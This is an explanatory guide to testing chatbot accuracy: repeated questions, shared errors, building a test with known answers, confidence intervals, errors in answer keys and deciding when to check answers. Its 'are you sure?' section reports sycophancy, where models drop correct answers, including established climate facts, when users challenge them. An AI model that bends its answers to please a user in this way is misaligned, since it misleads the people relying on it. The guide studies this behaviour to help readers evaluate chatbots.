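For this first report, Full Fact marked repeated replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The models gave accurate, reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. They also varied in how openly they credited their sources. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases,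 including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Several models gave a single answer for the whole UK when asked about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot can make that mistake every time it is asked, so repeating the question in the same words may never expose it, but adding "in Scotland" to the question might.

### Errors that come back every time

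Asking again reveals an error only when the answers differ, so it can't detect an error that a model makes every time. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these "stubborn" hallucinations. They can come from a popular misconception or a mistake copied across many pages. If a tourist board misprints a museum's opening date as 1897 and a dozen travel sites repeat it, the model may learn 1897 as firmly as it would have learned the right year.

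*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether agreement between repeated answers could separate correct answers from hallucinations, using only answers to which two small open models had given an average probability of at least 95%. The AUC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten further attempts.

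This was close to the hardest possible test for repetition, since a model that gives an answer 95% probability will rarely produce a different one. Repetition can still be useful for other answers, and in the SimpleQA experiment it removed about two-thirds of three models' errors. But the results mean that it loses its value where a model is most confident. A measure taken from inside the two models did better, with AUCs of 0.686 and 0.732, but people using a chatbot can't see it.

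Web search can also make a chatbot's errors more consistent. If each new conversation leads to the same page, the chatbot may repeat that page's mistake every time, and five matching answers amount to one source. If the links show that every answer cites the same page, the reader will learn more from finding an independent source than from asking a sixth time.

### Mistakes that different chatbots share

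Asking a different company's model helps catch errors that only one model makes. If two models give the same reference, for example, it is more likely to be real. How well this works for facts in general depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two chatbots each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about four questions, and when there are many possible wrong answers they will seldom pick the same one, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. But suppose they give the same wrong answer to ten questions, and each chatbot's other ten errors are on questions the other gets right. They then agree on 80 answers, 70 right and 10 wrong, so one in eight of the answers they agree on is wrong.

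Real chatbots do share errors. In February 2026, Full Fact began putting neutrally worded questions about claims circulating online to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, just before it published its own fact checks. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, and its list gives 33 of them as occurring before publication. In 12 of those 33 cases, models from at least two companies made the same mistake. In three of them, Grok, ChatGPT and at least one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture as real:

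- a cabin window on a Ryanair flight
- the Earth seen from the Artemis II mission
- a human chain around an Iranian power plant

In four other cases, the models gave different wrong answers. Grok described a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia as people trying to leave Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. A reader who compared the two answers could have seen that at least one of them was wrong.

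The list includes only claims on which at least one model failed, so 12 in 33 isn't the general rate at which chatbots share errors. Many of the questions were also about whether a picture was real, and with only two possible answers, chance agreement is common. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI objected that the trial had used a developer channel, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves.

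Chatbots that search the web may make the same errors because they use the same sources. Stanford HAI reports that in the news audit of six chatbots, English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall and among the top three in every region. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English.

### Answers that change because the facts did

A chatbot's answer may change because the facts have changed, rather than because it is guessing. If the number of people missing after a flood falls from 40 on Monday to 12 on Thursday, the correct answer changes too. Answering 40 on both days would be more consistent but less useful, because the figure would be out of date by Thursday.

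The answer can also change because better evidence has appeared. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its fact checks, every model that had accepted the fake Ryanair picture answered correctly. On the fake picture of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct themselves, but two other Gemini models repeated the error.

A later answer can also replace one mistake with another. Grok correctly answered that Keir Starmer hadn't banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, but it falsely quoted Mamdani as saying the country had "lost its moral compass". After a fact check came out, Grok dropped the false quotation but wrongly answered that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

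Asking the question the first few times within minutes helps the reader tell whether differing answers come from guessing or from a change in the facts, since the facts are unlikely to change that quickly. If answers from different days disagree, the reader can ask what date each figure refers to and open the most recent source.

### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

Many people test an answer by asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation. Unlike repeating the question, this signals that the user has doubts. Models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to want, a tendency known as sycophancy. This comes partly from training that rewards replies people rate highly. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that people, and the reward models trained on their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a truthful one.

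For a report by UNESCO and University College London, researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages on climate questions, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but often gave up established facts when users disagreed. After repeated challenges, accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points across 15 models, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). A single "are you sure?" is milder than repeated disagreement, so it may reduce accuracy less. Training text on climate change is also plentiful and the main facts are well established, which should make it easier for models to keep their correct answers.

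A chatbot's reversal when challenged is weak evidence that its first answer was wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when challenged, abandons 30 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Originally right | Originally wrong | Share originally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Kept its answer | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The chatbot is more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, but three-quarters of the answers it abandoned were right, because most of its first answers were right. A reader who assumes that an abandoned answer was wrong will therefore usually be mistaken. Keeping an answer is also weak evidence, raising the chance that it is right only from 80% to 83%.

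Asking the original question in a new conversation avoids pressuring the model, as long as the wording doesn't reveal which answer the reader expects. In the same conversation, "Which source gives the opening date?" is more useful than "Are you sure?" because the reply may contain something to check.

A reader who has found conflicting evidence can ask the chatbot about it: "A plaque on the building has the date 1889. How does that fit with 1887?" The chatbot may still back down too easily, but the reader can check its explanation. If it replies that the plaque marks the opening of a new wing, the reader can read the rest of the plaque.

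## Testing a chatbot on questions with known answers

People who regularly use a chatbot for one kind of work can test it with questions whose answers they have already looked up. The share it gets wrong is an estimate of how often it will be wrong on similar questions. This test also catches errors that the chatbot repeats every time, which asking the same question again would not reveal.

The example in this section is invented. A volunteer at an advice centre in Cardiff wants to use a chatbot to help with visitors' questions about benefits, housing, savings and council services, and tests it on 40 questions.

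### Choosing the questions

The questions need to resemble the ones people will ask the chatbot. The centre keeps a log of enquiries, so the volunteer takes every tenth entry until there are 35. Picking questions by hand would probably favour the memorable ones.

Questions that are too easy or too famous make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose it correctly answers 99% of questions about well-known facts and 70% of questions about local rules. It would score about 92% on a test with 30 questions of the first kind and 10 of the second, although the volunteer needs help almost entirely with local rules.

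Questions can also be too hard. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, started from questions that interested many users, then kept only those that remained challenging for models. This helps separate strong models from one another, but it makes their error rates higher than in ordinary use. The volunteer should keep the easy enquiries, in the same proportion as visitors ask them.

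The same benchmark uses only facts that don't change or puts the date in the question, and this rule is worth copying. The government can change the answer to "How much can an adult pay into ISAs?" (tax-free savings accounts) in any budget. Adding "in the 2025–26 tax year" to the question keeps the answer the same.

The questions also need to differ from each other. SimpleQA, which several of the tests described earlier used, has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that is bad at Colombian local history will fail most of them, so they provide much less information than 119 unrelated questions would. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a cleaner version of the benchmark with many such near-duplicates removed.

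The last five of the volunteer's 40 questions have no straightforward answer, because visitors sometimes ask about things that don't exist or that nobody has decided yet. One is what the ISA allowance will be in 2040. Another comes from a test that the British consumer organisation Which? ran in September 2025. *Can you trust AI?*, by its researcher Laughlin, describes asking six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. The questions on each subject included one with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One of these was how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure.

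### Writing the answers first

The volunteer writes down the answer to every question, along with the page it came from and the date, before asking the chatbot anything. A fluent reply can make a doubtful answer seem right, and a volunteer with no written answer to compare it with may be tempted to accept a reply that is only nearly correct.

The answers should come from primary sources, such as legislation, government guidance or a council's own page. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested chatbots before the 2024 UK general election with 100 questions taken from fact-checkers and from guides by organisations such as the Electoral Commission and the BBC. It used every question in the guides that had a clearly identifiable answer, so the researchers couldn't choose only questions they expected chatbots to fail.

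Writing the answer often reveals that a question is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", because many cases fit the first version. The volunteer has to be more careful about adding details. If visitors ask about "the speed limit" without naming a country, a test with "in Wales" added to every question measures how well the chatbot does when given a detail that visitors usually leave out. The volunteer can instead keep the visitors' wording and write an answer key that accepts either the Welsh limit or a reply asking which country they mean.

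### Using the same product and settings

The test should use the same product, subscription and settings as the real work. The search setting matters most. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models without search, and the best answered 55% of the questions correctly. With tools such as search switched on, performance was nearly perfect.

Two products from the same company can also differ. In the Which? test, Google's AI Overviews did better than its Gemini chatbot on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights. An overview appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so a fair comparison requires deciding how to count the other 12.

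Which? used a clean browser for each question. The volunteer can get most of the same effect by starting a new conversation each time. If the chatbot can remember past conversations, that memory should be on during the test only if it will be on in normal use. Likewise, the test should include instructions such as "answer only if you are sure" only if they will be part of normal use. It should leave out multiple-choice options, which raised scores in the news audit, because visitors don't provide them.

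A tester needs to ask each question only once. Asking all 40 questions three times shows how stable the answers are, but it tells you less about accuracy than asking 120 different questions would, because a chatbot that lacks a fact the first time will usually lack it the next time too.

### Marking the replies

Each reply is correct, partly correct, wrong or an abstention. Suppose the question is when a recycling centre opens and closes on Sundays, and the council's page gives 10 am to 4 pm.

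| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| "It's open from 10 until 4." | Correct |
| "I'm not certain, but I think 10 until 4." | Correct |
| "It opens at 10 am." | Partial |
| "It's open from 9 until 5." | Wrong |
| "It may be 10 until 4 or 9 until 5." | Abstention |
| "Please check the council's website." | Abstention |

The second and fifth rows follow the marking rules of Haas and colleagues. A hedged reply counts as an answer if it settles on one possibility, but a reply that lists several possibilities without choosing one counts as an abstention. Otherwise, a chatbot could score well by listing every plausible answer.

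They also tell the marker to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the key. This suits a benchmark of short facts but is too lenient for a volunteer who will pass on whole replies. If a reply gives the right opening hours but wrongly adds that residents need no proof of address, the visitor may make a wasted trip, so the volunteer marks it wrong.

For the five questions without a straightforward answer, the answer key describes what a good reply would say. For example, nobody has set the 2040 allowance, so a reply that says this is correct and one that invents a figure is wrong.

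Some marks will still depend on judgement. In the Reuters Institute test, ChatGPT-4o named three party leaders correctly but gave Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, a post he had recently left. The researchers marked the reply wrong but acknowledged that a more lenient marker might have called it partly correct. Before marking all the replies, the main researcher and the co-authors had separately marked samples and compared the results. The volunteer could likewise ask a colleague to mark ten replies independently, without saying which chatbot wrote them, and then compare their marks.

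The results of the volunteer's test are:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 30 | 3 | 2 | 35 |
| Questions without an answer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

Accuracy is 34 out of 40, or 85%. The error rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 75. Partial replies would have lowered the accuracy without raising the error rate, but there were none.

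The chatbot got 4 of the 38 questions it answered wrong, or 10.5%. The two abstentions make little difference here, but for a chatbot that abstained on half the questions, this figure would be double the error rate.

### How precise the result is

A different 40 questions from the same log would probably have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the volunteer repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

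The textbook 95% confidence interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of questions. For the volunteer's error rate, this gives about 1% to 19%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed with simulated tests that such intervals are too narrow when there are few questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If the chatbot makes no errors on the test, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its true error rate is exactly 0%.

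One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains that the formula comes from finding the highest and lowest true rates that a standard statistical test would not reject, given the result. Unlike the textbook method, the formula can't give a lower limit below zero.

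For the volunteer's accuracy, $\hat p$ is 0.85 and $n$ is 40, so

$$\frac{0.85 + 0.048 \pm 0.121}{1.096} \approx 0.71 \text{ and } 0.93$$

So the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. With $\hat p = 0.10$, the same formula gives an error rate between 4% and 23%, which means the chatbot might be wrong on anywhere from one question in 25 to nearly one in four.

Asking more questions narrows the interval, but it takes about four times as many to halve its width. With 160 questions and 16 errors, the error rate would still be 10%, and the interval would be 6–16%.

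Results for part of a test are much less precise. Suppose three of the four errors were among the 12 questions about rules that differ between Wales and England. That is an error rate of 25%, compared with 4% for the other 28. The intervals, 9–53% and 1–18%, overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, it is consistent with results from other tests on rules that vary by place, and the volunteer would be wise to check those answers more often while collecting more questions of that kind.

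The interval accounts only for chance in which questions came up, not for errors in the answer key or for visitors starting to ask about something new.

### When a chatbot makes no errors

Suppose the volunteer had asked only 30 questions and found no errors. If the chatbot's true error rate were 10%, the chance of this would still be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

The rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If there are no errors in $n$ questions, the true error rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. To get this, one finds the error rate $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

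$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a chatbot answers 30 questions without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 10%, or 9.5% by exact calculation. Showing with the same confidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time would take about 300 questions without an error.

Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment is free of the suspected harm, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, a volunteer who skims a chatbot's replies when marking them may find no errors because they missed them.

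### Comparing two chatbots

The volunteer then puts the same 40 questions to a second chatbot, B, which gets 30 right. The first chatbot, A, got 34 right, so it leads by ten percentage points.

| | B right | B not right |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 28 | 6 |
| **A not right** | 2 | 4 |

Giving both chatbots the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set. Both answered 28 questions correctly and both missed four, so only the other eight help show which is better. A got six of those right, and the other chatbot got two.

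The sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would happen if the chatbots were equally good. In that case, each of the eight questions would be like a coin toss. There are $2^8 = 256$ possible sequences. B wins two or fewer in $1 + 8 + 28 = 37$ of them, and A wins two or fewer in another 37. Therefore

$$p = \frac{37 + 37}{256} \approx 0.29$$

Two equally good chatbots would produce a gap this large about 29% of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5% before they treat a difference as real, so this test doesn't show a real difference between A and B. If the pattern continued over 100 questions, A would win 15 of 20 and that chance would fall to 4%.

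A result of 0.29 doesn't show that the chatbots are equal, either. If they cost the same and the volunteer has to pick one today, A is the better bet. But the result wouldn't justify paying much more for A, or telling other advice centres that it is more accurate.

Published comparisons can also rely on too few answers. In the Reuters Institute's test, ChatGPT-4o was correct 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%. With about 100 answers from each, the 95% Wilson intervals are 69–85% and 74–89%, so the figures alone don't establish which was more accurate.

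### Mistakes in the answer key

When a reply doesn't match the key, the key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics problems that specialists had written and solved. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. The model had been right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. After the last runs, the researchers also found that two questions hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

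Another group, mostly at Yale, audited six widely used physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, report where 308 apparent errors by a model came from:

| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Real error by the model | 19 |

One question didn't state which of two common conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The audit concentrated on questions the model had repeatedly failed, which tend to be faulty more often, so the proportion of faulty questions in the benchmarks as a whole is lower, though still high in places. Of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists examined only the 98 for which the grader had rejected all of the model's answers. They dropped 86 of these, and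 GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% on the full set to 79% on the remaining 116. Some of the low scores and poor calibration that models have had on that benchmark may therefore be due to errors in its answer key.

Simple factual questions can also be ambiguous or have disputed answers. At one stage of cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, or 12%. They removed 101 because the question was ambiguous or sources gave different answers, and 44 because sources disagreed about a number by more than 5%. They had already chosen to keep the questions that models found hardest, which probably raised the share.

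Answer keys can also be too exact. The original key gave the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 as 8,282, and the grader rejected 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. For small counts, such as the number of children someone had, the new key still requires an exact match. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points on the same 1,073 questions.

In a small test, one mistake in the answer key matters a lot. If one of the volunteer's four "wrong" replies turns out to be right, the error rate falls from 10% to 7.5% and the interval moves to 3–20%. So the volunteer should reopen the primary source for every reply marked wrong. Rechecking a few replies marked correct is also worthwhile, because a chatbot can repeat a mistake that the volunteer copied into the key. Rechecking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it.

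Another reason to recheck the answer key is that several chatbots disagree with it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged each question on which at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Of the flagged questions it checked, 24% had a wrong key, but in 65% the key was right and the models shared an error. In such cases, the volunteer should go back to the source instead of accepting the majority's answer.

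*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a more selective method from exam design, which checks how results on each question fit the test-takers' abilities. A question is suspicious if strong candidates miss it and weak ones get it right. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Two chatbots are too few for this method, but it would be sensible to recheck the two questions that only B got right. The audit also found that benchmark makers seldom revisit their answer keys after release and that the errors carry over into new benchmarks, so using a ready-made set of questions doesn't avoid the problem.

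### Letting another model do the marking

Large benchmarks use a language model to mark replies because there are too many for people to read. Jackson and colleagues tested several models as markers and chose the one that agreed most closely with human markers. Suzgun and colleagues had three models independently mark the free-text replies in their news audit.

Language models used to mark answers are still inconsistent on awkward replies. Haas and colleagues had one model mark each reply ten times, then read the replies on which its marks varied most. It had trouble with answers that were right but corrected something in the question, with approximate numbers, and with replies suggesting that the information didn't exist. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913. The answer key gave 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180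 an hour.

Older marking programs that compare formulas can do worse. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about the tension in a rope. The correct answer in the key was $\frac{\sqrt6}{18}P$, and the model answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}$. The two are equal, but the program gave the model no marks.

If a model marking the replies misjudges one in 20, it will misjudge about two of the volunteer's 40, which is half the number of errors the chatbot made. Forty short replies take less than an hour to mark by hand, so there is little reason to use a model. A model may be worth using for several hundred replies, provided a person also marks a random sample and reads every reply the model marks wrong.

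### When the product changes

The result applies to the chatbot as it was on the day of the test, and the company may not announce later changes. The volunteer should note the date, the product, the model's name if the chatbot displays it, and whether search was on.

Keeping the questions makes it easy to repeat the test, but the answer key needs checking first, since the rules may also have changed. Rerunning ten questions can reveal a serious decline, because four or more errors would occur only about 1% of the time if the error rate were still 10%. But ten correct answers aren't good evidence of an improvement, because a chatbot with a 26% error rate would still get all ten right about one time in 20.

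The volunteer should also avoid posting the questions and answers online. A chatbot with search could find the page, and a later model could learn the answers from it, so the score would go up without the chatbot getting any better at other questions.

### When to check an answer

The error rate can help the volunteer decide which answers to check. Checking is worth it when

$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{cost of error} > \text{cost of checking}$$

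Checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is higher than the break-even rate, which is the cost of checking divided by the cost of an error. This rule assumes that checking would reveal the error. If it would do so only half the time, the break-even rate doubles.

In a trivial case, a visitor wants to know when the recycling centre opens on a bank holiday. A wrong answer may leave them waiting outside for 15 minutes. The website doesn't list holiday hours, so checking means a five-minute phone call. With a 10% error rate, the expected wait from not checking is $0.10 \times 15 = 1.5$ minutes. Even at 23%, the top of the interval, it is about 3.5 minutes, which is still shorter than the call. Checking would save time on average only if the error rate were above 5/15, or 33%, so the volunteer can pass on the answer without checking.

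Suppose a visitor asks whether giving part of an inheritance to their daughter would affect their benefits. A wrong answer could cost them £1,500, and specialist advice would cost £200. The break-even rate is 200/1,500, or about 13%, which is within the 4–23% interval.

| Error rate used | Expected loss without checking | Cost of checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (bottom of the interval) | £60 | £200 | Don't check |
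| 10% (test result) | £150 | £200 | Don't check |
| 23% (top of the interval) | £345 | £200 | Check |

The test can't show whether checking saves money on average, so the volunteer has to choose which error rate to assume. For a serious question, it should be the top of the interval. Paying for advice when the true rate is low loses the visitor £200 at most, while going without it when the rate is high could lose them £1,500, perhaps with no way to get it back. Someone who faces this decision once can't make up a large loss with small savings on other occasions.

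The interval also doesn't account for factors that could make the real error rate higher than the test result. A visitor's situation may be more complicated than the questions in the log, the visitor may omit an important detail, or the chatbot may have changed since the test. The top of the interval provides some margin for these factors but doesn't measure them.

Always using the top of the interval would be too cautious for an organisation that handled thousands of small questions and could absorb the occasional loss. It would spend too much, and the middle of the interval would be a better guide.

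For many serious questions, the choice of figure makes no difference because checking takes so little time. Suppose a wrong deadline for challenging a benefit decision could also cost a visitor £1,500, but the volunteer can check the date on an official page in a few minutes, using perhaps £2 of their time. The break-even error rate is then 0.13%, far below the bottom of the interval. By the rule of three, the chatbot would have to answer about 2,250 test questions without an error before the volunteer could justify skipping the check.
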